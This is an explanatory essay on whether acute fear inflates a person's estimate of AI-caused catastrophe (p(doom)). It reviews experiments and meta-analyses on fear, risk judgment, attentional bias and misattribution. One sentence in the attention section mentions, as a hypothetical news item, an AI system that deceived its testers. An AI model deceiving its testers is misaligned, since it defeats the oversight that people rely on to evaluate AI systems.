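# Anxiety, inflated risk estimates, and whether calming down makes them more accurate

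## The question and the four steps of the argument

A *doom estimate* is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who follow the subject often write it p(doom), and researchers and executives have publicly given figures from almost zero to almost one. Some people arrive at their figure through months of reading and argument, others in a state of *acute distress*, meaning strong fear or anxiety that lasts for hours, days or weeks and then passes. Since 1983 psychologists have run experiments on whether frightened people give higher probabilities to dangers of all kinds. Their results bear on how someone should interpret a doom estimate that was high while she was frightened and fell after she calmed down.

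In a hypothetical case, a woman with no technical training reads alarming AI news for a week and hardly sleeps. At the worst point, a friend asks her how likely AI is to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, before 2100, and she says 50%. A month later, when she is sleeping and working normally, the friend asks again in the same words and she says 20%. She has learned little in between. She had never put a number on the risk before the bad week, so she has no earlier estimate to compare with either answer.

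It matters that the friend uses the same words, because people mean different things by doom. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control that most humans survive. They also differ over the time span, and over whether to assume that governments and companies will try to prevent the outcome. Anyone can go from 50% to 20% by switching between these questions without changing their beliefs, but the reader in this case has not switched questions.

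Evidence doesn't explain the drop either. A probability of 50% means odds of one to one, and 20% means odds of one to four. To justify the move by evidence alone, she would need to have found something four times as likely to turn up if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. She found no such evidence. Her two estimates therefore rest on nearly the same information, which supports at most one of them and possibly neither. The thirty-point drop is also much larger than the random day-to-day variation in estimates on such an uncertain subject, and it happened just as her fear lifted.

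She may have made a *correction*. Fear had pushed her estimate above what the evidence supports, and when the fear went away, the estimate fell to where it should have been. Or the change may have been *motivated reassurance*, in which she moved from 50% to 20% because 20% is easier to live with, whatever the evidence supports. Both could be partly right. Perhaps fear had added fifteen points that she did well to drop, and the wish to feel better then took off another fifteen. The two terms also describe different aspects of a revision, since "correction" refers to its effect on accuracy and "motivated reassurance" to its motive. Someone who lowers an estimate purely for comfort might therefore land nearer the truth by luck, but she would have no good reason to trust the result.

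Moral philosophers have long had both suspicions about moral judgments. John Rawls wanted moral theory to start from "considered judgments", the ones people make in circumstances that favour getting the answer right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these circumstances exclude both being scared or upset and standing to gain or lose from the answer. During the bad week the reader is scared. A month later she stands to gain, since a low estimate lets her sleep. Rawls was writing about right and wrong, not the chances of future events, and Edward (2022) argues that even in moral philosophy excluding anxious states has at least two major problems. Still, the parallel is a useful warning that rejecting the frightened estimate doesn't show that the calm one is any good.

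### Probability, severity, worry and risk-taking

People use the word "risk" for several things that need to be kept separate in this argument. *Judged probability* is how likely a person says an event is. *Severity* is how bad the event would be. *Worry* is how much the thought of the event troubles them. *Risk-taking* is the person's behavior, meaning which dangers they accept and what they accept them in return for.

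Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, use the example of a brain tumour. Most people would agree that their chance of getting one is extremely low, but some of them are afraid of it anyway, and they would presumably also call it about as severe as an illness can be. Suppose a man who thinks this way is offered good money to join a drug trial that slightly raises the chance of a tumour. If he is short of cash, he may sign up despite his fear. A richer man who gives the same low probability and never thinks about tumours may turn the offer down. An observer could not infer from either man's choice what probability he has in mind.

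Ferrer and colleagues also separate out a gut-level sense of vulnerability that goes with being able to picture the diagnosis easily. Their questionnaire has one item each on how likely the illness is, how fearful the person is of it, and how vulnerable she feels. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, similarly distinguishes perceived risk, which calls for a more intellectual judgment, from worry, which is an emotional reaction, and notes that the two need not be closely related.

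The argument about the reader concerns only judged probability. Frightened people may worry more, or turn down more gambles, because they mind bad outcomes more than calm people do, not because they think those outcomes more likely. Even if the reader's revised estimate of 20% is better than her original 50%, it does not follow that she was silly to be afraid. Extinction is equally severe at either probability, and a one-in-five chance of it would justify a great deal of worry.

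### Where the fear comes from, and how long it lasts

Psychologists who study emotion and judgment distinguish feelings by their source. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) define incidental affect as feeling unrelated to the judgment, such as a mood, and integral affect as feeling that is part of a person's mental picture of what she is judging. *Incidental fear* is therefore fear caused by something unrelated to the hazard. A driver who narrowly escapes a crash and then answers a survey about AI brings incidental fear to the survey. *Integral fear* comes from the hazard itself, as when the reader lies awake worrying about AI and someone asks her about it.

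Real distress usually mixes integral and incidental anxiety. After four nights without sleep, the reader is probably also anxious about her job and her health, and some of that anxiety would count as incidental. But most of her fear is integral, which makes her case harder than the driver's. The articles that frightened her may well have contained information about AI, while a near miss on the road contains none.

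The other distinction is between *state anxiety*, which is what a person feels at the moment, and *trait anxiety*, which is a lasting disposition to feel anxious. Questionnaires measure state anxiety by asking people how they feel right now, and trait anxiety by asking how they generally feel. The reader's state anxiety changed a great deal in a month. Her trait anxiety presumably did not, so it cannot explain the gap between her two numbers, although it could have raised both. For the same reason, a finding that habitually anxious people give higher probabilities than others would be only indirect evidence about how one person's estimates change as her fear comes and goes.

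### Bias, calibration and an event that happens at most once

Calling the 50% estimate distorted means that it was wrong in a particular direction, not only that fear influenced it. *Bias* is consistent error in one direction from the true or best-supported value. *Calibration* is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe the simplest check, which is to compare the average predicted risk with the rate at which the event occurs. If the average prediction is higher, the model overestimates risk.

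Suppose someone judges a hundred hazards twice, once frightened and once calm. She gives each one a 50% chance of happening when frightened and 20% when calm. If 20 of the hazards then happen, her calm estimates were calibrated and her frightened ones were thirty percentage points too high. If 45 happen instead, her frightened estimates were only five points too high, while her calm ones were twenty-five points too low. Fear raised her estimates by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it made them more accurate. Her frightened estimates are closer to the actual rate only when more than 35 of the hazards happen, because 35% is the midpoint between her two estimates.

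Unbiased estimates are not necessarily calibrated, either. Suppose someone gives each of ten hazards a 10% chance and each of ten others a 50% chance, for an average of 30%. If three hazards in each group happen, the overall rate is also 30%, so her estimates are unbiased on average, but they are too low for the first group and too high for the second.

This arithmetic doesn't work on a single doom estimate. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who have the event and 200 who do not for drawing a precise calibration curve. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, and one on the scale the reader fears would leave few people to record it. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that outcome will have had a probability of 80% under a 20% estimate and 50% under a 50% estimate, so it would favour the lower estimate by only 1.6 to one. That evidence would also come far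 too late to help anyone decide which estimate to believe now.

One way round this is to score the forecaster instead of the forecast. If someone's probabilities on elections and epidemics have held up, perhaps her probabilities on AI deserve some trust. This assumes that people who are good at short-range forecasting can also make good long-range forecasts. Michael Dickens (2025), drawing on a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, points out in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* that nobody knows whether they can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and reject any use of such numbers in government.

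Their scepticism makes the reader's problem harder but doesn't entirely remove it. For an event that either happens or does not, the "true" probability has to mean the figure that a careful person would reach from the evidence available today. The evidence may support only a wide range. If it supports anything between 1% and 30%, her later estimate of 20% falls inside the range and her earlier estimate of 50% falls outside, so it makes sense to call the later one better. If it supports anything between 1% and 90%, it gives no reason to prefer either estimate, and the dispute about which was distorted matters much less.

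### The argument for the calmer number

The case for calling the reader's revision a correction has four premises.

1. Fear from one source raises the judged probability of other hazards.
2. This also holds when the fear is about the very hazard in question, including a hazard with no track record.
3. The raised estimate is further from the truth than the calm one.
4. Calming down removes the distortion without adding another.

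If all four hold, the calmer estimate is probably the more accurate of the two.

The first premise is about incidental fear, meaning fear caused by something unrelated to the risk being estimated. It does not strictly apply to the reader, because her fear and her estimate were both about AI. It comes first because incidental fear allows a clean test. When a scare on the road raises someone's estimate of AI catastrophe, the rise cannot be a response to evidence, because the scare provided no evidence about AI.

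That inference fails with integral fear. The articles frightened the reader and informed her at the same time, so her 50% may have been partly a sensible reaction to what she had read. A defender of the argument can reply that she still had the information a month later, so it cannot explain the difference between the two numbers. That reply works if she still gave the information due weight, but people forget arguments or stop thinking about them. The clause about track records complicates the argument further. Someone afraid of floods can look up how often her river has burst its banks, and the figure may restrain her estimate. No such figure exists for AI. Its absence could let fear affect the estimate more, or it could mean that we can learn little about this danger from findings about familiar ones.

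The midpoint matters for the third premise. Evidence that fear raises estimates establishes only the direction of the change, and an increase is certain to make an estimate less accurate only if it was already at or above the right level. If calm people have an *optimism bias*, a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, fear could bring their estimates closer to the truth. In the reader's case, the calm estimate is closer only if the best-supported value, which nobody can look up, is below the midpoint of 35%.

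The last premise concerns the month in between, which is easy to overlook because calm feels like the absence of an influence. Unlike someone waiting for a drug to wear off, the reader may have stopped reading the news, sought out cheerful people, or told herself that experts always exaggerate. Any of these could push her estimate below what the evidence supports. Feelings about AI can also make the risk seem smaller. People worried about AI already argue over how much weight gut reactions deserve, and Joe Carlsmith, who found doom less plausible by gut feeling than by reasoning, now gives his gut less weight than he used to.

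The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true. But even if a premise is false, the calm estimate of 20% could be closer to the truth for reasons unrelated to fear, so 41% is not the probability that 20% is the better estimate. A false premise would remove this reason for preferring the estimate she gave after sleeping, but it would not show that 50% was right.

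## Experiments on fear and the judged probability of unrelated hazards

To test the first premise, researchers need to scare people without telling them anything about the hazards they will judge. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky did this in four experiments with 557 participants in all, reported in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). Participants read a brief report written like a newspaper story. For some, it described a tragic event such as a fatal stabbing. Participants then estimated the frequency of many risks and other unwelcome events. Those who had read about a tragedy gave higher estimates, including for hazards unrelated to the story.

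After people read a story about a stabbing, their estimates of homicide rose no more than their estimates of natural hazards. Johnson and Tversky had expected the story to raise estimates of homicide more than estimates of less similar dangers.

This is good evidence that feelings, not information, moved the participants' estimates. A report of one stabbing is weak evidence about how common stabbings are, so someone using it only as information would raise her estimate for homicide but not her estimates for natural hazards. If the reader's bad week affected her as the stories affected these participants, her estimates for pandemics and plane crashes should have risen along with her estimate for AI.

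A report of a happy event instead lowered risk estimates by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky therefore showed that estimates move with mood in both directions. A reader who has gone from frightened to cheerful may still be making estimates influenced by mood.

Their experiments do not fully establish the premise. They asked people to estimate frequencies, which convert easily into probabilities for things that happen every year but not for something that has never happened. They also changed people's mood in general. Someone who reads about a stabbing may feel sad or angry as well as afraid, so the results cannot show that fear in particular caused the effect. There seems to be no published direct replication, even though the experiments have been influential. The four experiments had 557 participants in total, an average of about 140 each, whom the experimenters then divided among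 the different stories.

### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky's results suggested that any bad mood raises estimates of risk. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, predicted instead that fear and anger would have opposite effects, since frightened people feel uncertain and out of control while angry people feel certain and in control. As predicted, they reported that fearful people gave pessimistic risk estimates and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and made riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

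Lerner and Keltner's paper contains four studies. The first measured risk-taking rather than judged probability, by having 75 students choose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting an epidemic. In the second, 601 people filled in questionnaires at home about how fearful, angry and happy they generally were, then rated their chances of experiencing future events such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. For the third, Lerner and Keltner picked 118 people who scored high on one of the three emotions and low on the other two, and an experimenter took their ratings face to face. The fourth was the only study in which they made people afraid or angry before asking for estimates.

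Measuring people's fear does not by itself show that fear raises their risk estimates, because habitually fearful people differ from others in many ways, some of which may give them good reason for pessimism. A woman with poor health, a shaky marriage and a dangerous job may be more fearful than her friends and also rate her chances of illness, divorce and injury higher than they rate their own. Her ratings could be accurate, and her fear need not have caused them. The fourth study avoids this problem because the experimenters induced the fear. It also concerns state anxiety, which is what changed in the reader's case.

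Lerner and Keltner had already reported the contrast between fearful and angry dispositions in 2000. In a summary of that work, the Stanford Center on Longevity adds that making people aware of their own thinking as they judge a risk can weaken the influence of emotion. If so, someone who suspects that fear is affecting her estimate may be less influenced by it than a participant who suspects nothing.

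### A replication with 780 people

For two decades nobody published a direct replication of these studies, although researchers cited them thousands of times. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, a registered report, which means reviewers approved the methods before anyone collected data. They did so partly because some of the original p-values (0.055 and 0.08) were above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Lerner and Keltner had counted those results as support by using one-tailed tests, which allow for an effect only in the predicted direction.

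Lu and colleagues recruited 780 Americans online. They did not replicate the fourth study because they wanted to confirm the associations first and thought that emotions should be induced in a well-controlled laboratory. Their replication therefore covers habitual fear but does not test whether fear affects risk estimates.

Participants rated how likely they were to experience each of 23 future events, some good and some bad, compared with other online workers of the same age and sex. The scale ran from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely), and the researchers reversed the scores for bad events so that a higher score always meant more optimism. These ratings measure how people see their chances relative to others', not how probable they think an event is. A woman who thinks car theft is rampant can still rate her own chances as average if she thinks everyone else's car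 is equally at risk. The comparison would make little sense for human extinction, since no one could expect to be at much more risk than their neighbours.

With anger and happiness held constant, more fearful people were less optimistic. In the accepted manuscript, Lu and colleagues give a coefficient of −0.21 for all events together, −0.36 for events they class as ambiguous and −0.14 for the rest. The manuscript's means and standard deviations show that these coefficients are in scale points, although they are labelled β, a symbol many psychologists reserve for standardised coefficients. Each extra point on the fear questionnaire therefore went with 0.21 points less optimism overall. A person one standard deviation higher in fear was about 0.20 standard deviations less optimistic overall, 0.25 for ambiguous events and 0.14 for unambiguous ones.

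Lerner and Keltner had people rate how certain and how controllable each event seemed, and called an event "ambiguous" if it fell in the middle. An event that seemed clearly uncertain and clearly uncontrollable counted as unambiguous. Most people would probably put AI catastrophe in that group, along with being in a car accident. So the finding that fear had more influence on estimates for ambiguous events doesn't show that it has the most influence where the facts are least clear, or that it especially affects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

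The pattern also depends on who classified the events as ambiguous or unambiguous. The coefficients of −0.36 and −0.14 use Lerner and Keltner's original classification. When Lu and colleagues classified the events by their own participants' ratings, the coefficient for fear was −0.17 for ambiguous events and −0.22 for unambiguous ones. Six of the seven events in this new ambiguous group were good ones, such as winning an award or doubling one's income, so the comparison mixes ambiguity with whether the event is welcome. I would not draw conclusions about AI from either version.

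According to the published abstract, the theory failed "for negative events", but the failed prediction was about anger, so it is less damaging to the first premise than it sounds. The theory predicted that angry people would be optimistic about bad events, and they were pessimistic (a coefficient of −0.20). Fearful people were also pessimistic about bad events (−0.22), as the theory predicted. Angry people were optimistic about good events, such as a pay rise or public recognition. The first premise concerns bad events, and for those, both fear and anger were associated with pessimism, as Johnson and Tversky's view of bad moods would lead one to expect.

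These coefficients may also be too low for a case like the reader's. Fearful people in the sample tended to be less happy (a correlation of −0.68), so when the researchers held happiness constant, they removed whatever part of the pessimism came with unhappiness. Without that control, the correlation between fear and optimism was −0.39 for all events and −0.36 for bad ones. A week of acute distress would normally bring both fear and unhappiness, and the reader needs to know how far the two together moved her estimate.

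Even so, the fearful participants tended to be optimistic about their own risk. The average participant scored 1.28 on the reversed scale for bad events, which means she thought she was less likely than her peers to experience them. Based on the simple correlation, someone one standard deviation more fearful than average would score about 0.86, and would still think she was safer than most of her peers.

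In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) recommended the report after peer review. The title fairly describes the evidence for the theory as a whole. The link between habitual fear and pessimism was the best supported part.

### The average of 136 results

Studies differ in how they frighten people and what they ask them afterwards. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 50 articles, with 9,544 participants in 68 separate samples, concentrating on incidental fear. They converted each result into a correlation, r, which is positive if more fear went with higher estimates of risk or with less risk-taking. The average was 0.22, which is small to moderate by the usual conventions. Johnson and Tversky's paper is not among their references, so the average does not include the 1983 experiments.

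The figure of 0.22 covers both choices between gambles and estimates of risk. The 63 results on risk estimation have a simple mean of 0.17, as do the 43 of them that concern only how likely an outcome is, not how bad it would be. The 0.22 comes from a statistical model that allows for several results from the same sample, so it is not directly comparable with the simple mean. If each sample counts once, the averages are 0.22 for estimation and 0.21 for choices, so the lower figure of 0.17 does not show that fear affects estimates less than choices.

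Results on estimation were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for choices. Across the whole collection, individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in four cases frightened people took significantly more risk than others.

Wake and colleagues also compared types of study. Experiments that induced fear averaged 0.15, studies of habitual fear in people without a diagnosis averaged 0.16, and comparisons between patients with anxiety disorders and healthy people averaged 0.33. The agreement between the first two is mildly reassuring, because if differences in people's lives explained the pessimism of habitually fearful people, we would expect a larger average for habitual fear than for experiments. However, all three averages mix choices with estimates, and the paper gives no separate average for the effect of induced fear on judged likelihood, which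 the premise depends on.

The clinical figure is a particularly poor guide. Its two largest results, 0.80 and 0.84, come from one article in which participants made choices for real rewards. The mean of the other 17 results is about 0.27. People with a diagnosed disorder also differ from healthy people in ways other than how frightened they feel on the day of the test.

If fear raises risk estimates and anger lowers them, as Lerner and Keltner argue, the gap between frightened and angry people should be wider than the gap between frightened people and those in a neutral mood. In the same data, however, Wake and colleagues found a smaller average effect when the comparison group was angry (0.13) than when it was neutral (0.25). The difference was not statistically significant, and only 15 results used an angry comparison group, but it is in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction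 and agrees with what Lu and colleagues later found for bad events.

Researchers may also have failed to publish studies that found no effect. Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished null results to make their average statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no cluster of p-values just under 0.05, which would have suggested that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach significance. These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artefact, but they are much weaker evidence that its size is right. Adding just 136 unpublished results of zero, equal to the total number of results in the collection, would halve a simple average.

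### A large study of risk-taking that found no effect

Recent evidence on choices gives a reason to take that worry seriously. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a study, planned in detail in advance, with 7,000 online participants. Participants watched film clips chosen to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, and then made risky decisions for real money. A control group made the same decisions without a clip, and a separate group rated the emotions the clips produced.

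The clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but the researchers found no evidence that any emotion changed risk-taking. Risk-taking did not differ significantly between positive and negative emotions, or between the emotional groups and the control group.

This result is awkward because choices with tangible rewards showed some of the largest effects in the collection assembled by Wake and colleagues, averaging 0.31 against 0.14 for choices without them. The use of film might explain the difference. The six earlier results that used video clips averaged only 0.08, while still images and written scenarios each averaged above 0.30. But six results are few, and if the earlier average was right, clips that produce large changes in emotion should have produced some change in choices.

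Lu and colleagues found no association between habitual fear and risk preference either. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, who found no evidence that incidental fear affects decisions under risk.

None of this directly contradicts the first premise, which is about judged probability, not risk-taking. Someone choosing between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $20 knows the odds however frightened she is. Fear could raise her estimates of the risk of floods, cancer and AI catastrophe without changing whether she takes the coin toss. In Lu and colleagues' sample, fearful people were more pessimistic about their futures but no less willing to gamble.

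The null result removes some indirect support for the claim that fear raises judged probability. The overall average of 0.22 comes partly from experiments about choices, and those now look weaker. The result also shows that a much larger study can fail to reproduce an average effect found in smaller ones. No one has yet run a comparable test of likelihood estimates, which would need thousands of participants, a fear unrelated to the hazards, and a request for plain probabilities. For now, the first premise rests mainly on Johnson and Tversky's experiments, Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, and the likelihood results in the meta-analysis. Together they make it more likely than not that incidental fear raises estimates, though the true effect may well be smaller than the published average.

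### The effect in percentage points

A correlation of 0.17 means little to someone who wants to know how far fear might have moved a doom estimate. When a study compares two groups of equal size, a standard formula converts r into the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.17 this gives 0.34 / 0.985, or about 0.35. The average frightened person's estimate is then about a third of a standard deviation above the average calm person's.

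Calculating the effect in percentage points also requires knowing how much people's estimates vary. Suppose a group of calm drivers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A similar group who had each just escaped a crash would then average about 27%. The table shows the same calculation for the other averages, and for a population whose estimates vary more.

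| Average from Wake and colleagues | r | Gap in standard deviations | Gap if estimates vary by 20 points | Gap if they vary by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that induced fear (choices and estimates) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 6 points | 9 points |
| Likelihood estimates (all designs) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 7 points | 10 points |
| All results | 0.22 | 0.45 | 9 points | 14 points |
| Clinical comparisons (choices and estimates) | 0.33 | 0.70 | 14 points | 21 points |

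The gap depends as much on the spread of the estimates as on the correlation. The 20-point spread in the example is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Among people whose estimates cluster around 2%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, r = 0.17 would correspond to a gap of less than 2 points.

With a gap of this size, the two groups' estimates still overlap considerably. If both groups' estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen frightened person gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen calm one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A single estimate of 27% is therefore not enough to tell whether the person who gave it was afraid.

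The reader's estimate fell by 30 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an average gap that large would require a correlation of 0.6, more than three times the average for likelihood estimates. An effect of fear as large as the one found in these studies would account for about a quarter of her drop. People differ, so her estimates may move a great deal when she is frightened, but she has no particular reason from these studies to think so.

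If the effect grows with fear, hers could have been several times larger, because a week of dread is much worse than a frightening story in a laboratory. Wake and colleagues checked whether studies with a bigger difference in reported fear also found a bigger effect. The correlation was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 53 results. However, the studies differed in many other respects, and an ethics committee would not let researchers frighten participants so badly that they couldn't sleep for four nights. Severe distress could still have a much larger effect than a mild scare, but the experiments don't support that assumption, and attributing the whole 30 points to fear depends on it.

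## How fear changes a probability estimate

Whether a week of dread moves an estimate further than a brief scare depends on how fear affects the estimate. Psychologists have proposed that frightened people take in more of the threatening information around them, that they treat the fear itself as evidence of danger, and that frightening outcomes come to mind more easily and in more detail. More than one of these explanations could apply to the reader, but they lead to different predictions, and some have much better support than others.

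### Attention to threat

On the first account, an anxious person notices threatening things sooner or keeps her attention on them longer. She therefore takes in more bad news than good and estimates the danger from a lopsided sample. If a news site carries one article about an AI system that deceived its testers and another about a way to catch such deception, she reads the first and skims the second. Her estimate would be too high even if she reasoned perfectly from what she had noticed.

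Psychologists often use the dot-probe task to test whether anxious people look at threats first. Two pictures appear side by side on a screen, one threatening (say, an angry face) and one neutral. They vanish after a fraction of a second, and a target appears where one of them was. The participant presses a key as soon as she identifies the target. If she was already looking at the angry face, she should respond faster when the target replaces that face than when it replaces the neutral one. The difference between her two average response times, in milliseconds, is her bias score, and a positive score means her attention went towards the threat.

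*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (Bar-Haim, Lamy and colleagues, 2007) pooled 172 studies that used this task and similar ones, with 2,263 anxious participants and 1,768 others. The anxious participants' bias towards threat was just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45). The bias was about as large in anxious people without a diagnosis as in patients, and the non-anxious participants had none.

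For the dot-probe task, later evidence has been much less favourable. Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification*, point out that the 2007 figures for patients on this task came from groups of about 20 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the reported size, a study would need 99 patients and 99 healthy people. They found larger samples in trials of a treatment that trains anxious patients to look away from threats, where researchers measured each patient's bias before the training began. The trials were not designed to test this initial bias, so a score near zero was less likely to prevent publication. Across 13 trials and 1,005 patients, the average bias was 1.8 milliseconds (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.3). The trials had no healthy comparison group, but according to the theory, patients should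 have a clear bias of their own, and these patients had almost none.

The dot-probe task itself may be part of the problem. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* reports tests on 9,600 participants, in which no version of the task had an internal reliability above zero. This means a participant's score on some trials didn't help predict her score on the rest. Such random error largely cancels out over a thousand people, so it can't explain the average of 1.8 milliseconds, but it does make the scores useless for deciding which individuals have a bias. In *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014) classified 34% of 106 highly anxious people as biased towards threats, 21% as biased away from them, and another 34% as biased towards some kinds of threat and away from others. That could mean that anxious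 people differ a great deal, but much of the variety may be noise, because the classification used dot-probe scores.

Perhaps anxious people notice threats no faster than others but are slower to turn their attention away. This seems closer to the reader's bad week, when she kept going back to the same alarming articles. Watson, Pearson and Le Pelley (2025), in *Isolating delayed attentional disengagement from biased orienting to signals of threat*, reviewed 58 datasets and concluded that most could not distinguish being slow to turn away from being quick to notice. They combined the 14 that could, with 759 participants, and found that anxious people took longer to move their attention away from threats, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.32), although the results varied widely and the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.62.

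Even this effect may have little to do with attention. In nine of the 14 datasets, participants may have been slow because a frightening picture slows every response (behavioural freezing). The other five datasets, with 261 participants, came from tasks that rule this out. In those, the effect was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.50). The published abstract describes the effect as having disappeared, which is a little strong, because 0.20 is not zero and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller analysis may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also note that participants lost nothing by lingering on a threat in any of these tasks, so the results can't show whether anxious people were unable to look away or simply didn't bother.

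There is even less evidence that attention changes probability estimates. A dot-probe study measures how quickly someone presses a key after seeing a face, not how likely they think something is. Other researchers have found that people with phobias overestimate their chances of meeting what they fear. *The Missing Pieces of the Puzzle*, a 2020 review, calls this encounter bias and distinguishes it from consequence bias, which is overestimating how bad the meeting would be. These correspond roughly to judged probability and severity. But according to *Varying expectancies and attention bias in phobic and non-phobic individuals* (2013), researchers had until then studied expectations and attention separately, and ten years later *Spider vs. guns* could still cite only a few studies of the two together. In those studies, the experimenters told people how likely a spider was to appear and then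 had them search for a target among pictures. They were testing whether expectations guide attention, but explaining the reader's 50% would require evidence of the reverse effect.

Kress and Aue (2019), in *Learning to Look at the Bright Side of Life*, tested whether changing what people look at changes what they expect. For two weeks, 149 people did daily computer exercises, which trained some of them to attend to accepting faces and away from rejecting ones. The paper's title describes the result as an increase in optimism bias. This is some evidence that attention affects expectations, but it comes from a single study, and the training made people more hopeful rather than more afraid.

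Attention to the surroundings also can't explain the results of the experiments that best support the first premise. Johnson and Tversky's participants read one story and then estimated the frequency of many hazards from memory. They had no mix of good and bad news in front of them, so fear could not have changed which parts they noticed.

### Fear as evidence

According to the account in Västfjäll and colleagues' 2016 review, people usually judge how dangerous something is by how they feel about it, a shortcut that saves them from going through everything they know about it. The shortcut fails when they attribute a feeling to the wrong source, which psychologists call misattribution. Suppose a driver has just escaped a crash, and her heart is still racing when a friend asks her how dangerous AI is. She mistakes her unease for a reaction to AI and gives a higher number than she would have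 given that morning.

If misattribution is the cause, pointing out where the feeling came from should remove its effect on the judgment, even if the person feels no better. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found this pattern in 1983. People's moods varied with the weather and affected how satisfied they said they were with their lives. After a reminder about the weather, their moods no longer affected their answers. However, Schwarz and Clore asked about life satisfaction rather than a probability, and a person's mood is arguably relevant to life satisfaction in a way that it isn't to the chance of a flood.

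DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, applied the idea to probabilities in four studies. Emotions raised estimates of events that matched them, so sadness and anger had different effects on how likely people thought sad and angering events were. Two of the other studies repeated this result and supported the view that people used the emotion as information rather than remembering more events that fitted it. In the last study, the source of the emotion was obvious and some participants tried harder to be accurate. Their bias reversed, presumably because they overcorrected for a feeling they distrusted.

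These results are somewhat at odds with Lerner and Keltner's claim that anger makes people optimistic, but they fit better with Lu et al.'s finding that habitually angry people were pessimistic about bad events. However, DeSteno et al. studied sadness and anger, so applying their conclusion to fear is an extrapolation.

Some people treat fear as evidence of danger even when they know where the fear came from. Arntz and colleagues (1995) gave people short scripts that independently varied whether the situation was objectively dangerous and whether it included an anxious reaction. People with anxiety disorders rated the danger as higher when the script included anxiety, while people without a disorder relied on the objective facts. Gasper and Clore (1998) reported a similar result. According to Västfjäll and colleagues' summary, chronically anxious people kept using their mood as a guide after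 the researchers had drawn attention to its true source.

Västfjäll and his coauthors also expect strong emotions to affect unrelated judgments less than vague moods do, because someone feeling a strong emotion usually knows what caused it. As the emotion fades, she may be left with a general unease that is easier to misattribute because she no longer has its cause in mind. If they are right, the reader's estimates of plane crashes and pandemics might have been more distorted a few days after her worst night than during it. This is a theoretical prediction, and the same review allows that some effects of specific emotions may persist even when people know the cause. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the effect simply grows with the fear.

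The reader may have counted the same articles twice in her doom estimate, first by raising it because of what she read and then by raising it again because she felt so afraid. This error would be double counting rather than misattribution, because her fear really was a reaction to AI.

### Ease of recall and vivid images

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works well much of the time, since common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when an event is easy to bring to mind for some other reason, such as heavy news coverage or a recent fright. Someone who has spent four nights picturing the end of the world can picture it more easily, and may therefore think it more likely.

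How easily people recall something can affect their risk estimates more than how much they recall. Rothman and Schwarz (1998) asked some people for three kinds of behaviour that increase the risk of heart disease and others for eight. Those asked for eight were more likely to report that they were not vulnerable to heart disease. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as a sign that they were safe.

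Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008), in *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, combined this technique with a frightening reminder. They worked in Sweden a few months after the December 2004 tsunami, which left more than 600 Swedes dead or missing. In their second study, 125 people rated how likely they were to experience 15 events, including an early heart attack, gum problems and professional recognition. Beforehand, the control group wrote down the first three images that the word "round" brought to mind, while everyone else did the same for "tsunami". The tsunami groups then listed other major natural disasters from the past century. Some people had to name two, which is easy, and others had to name six.

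On an index where lower scores mean more pessimism, the control group averaged −0.19. People who had thought about the tsunami and named two other disasters averaged −0.96, but those who had named six averaged −0.22, almost the same as the controls. The group that named six was less pessimistic than the group that named two even though both were about equally unhappy, with well-being scores of 3.82 and 3.95 compared with 4.86 for the controls.

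The researchers' explanation is that struggling to name six disasters made people doubt that their feelings were a good guide to risk. It is less plausible that the struggle simply taught them that disasters are rare, because none of the 15 events was a natural disaster, and the rarity of earthquakes has no bearing on the risk of gum problems. The study therefore supports availability no more strongly than it supports the idea that people use feelings as evidence.

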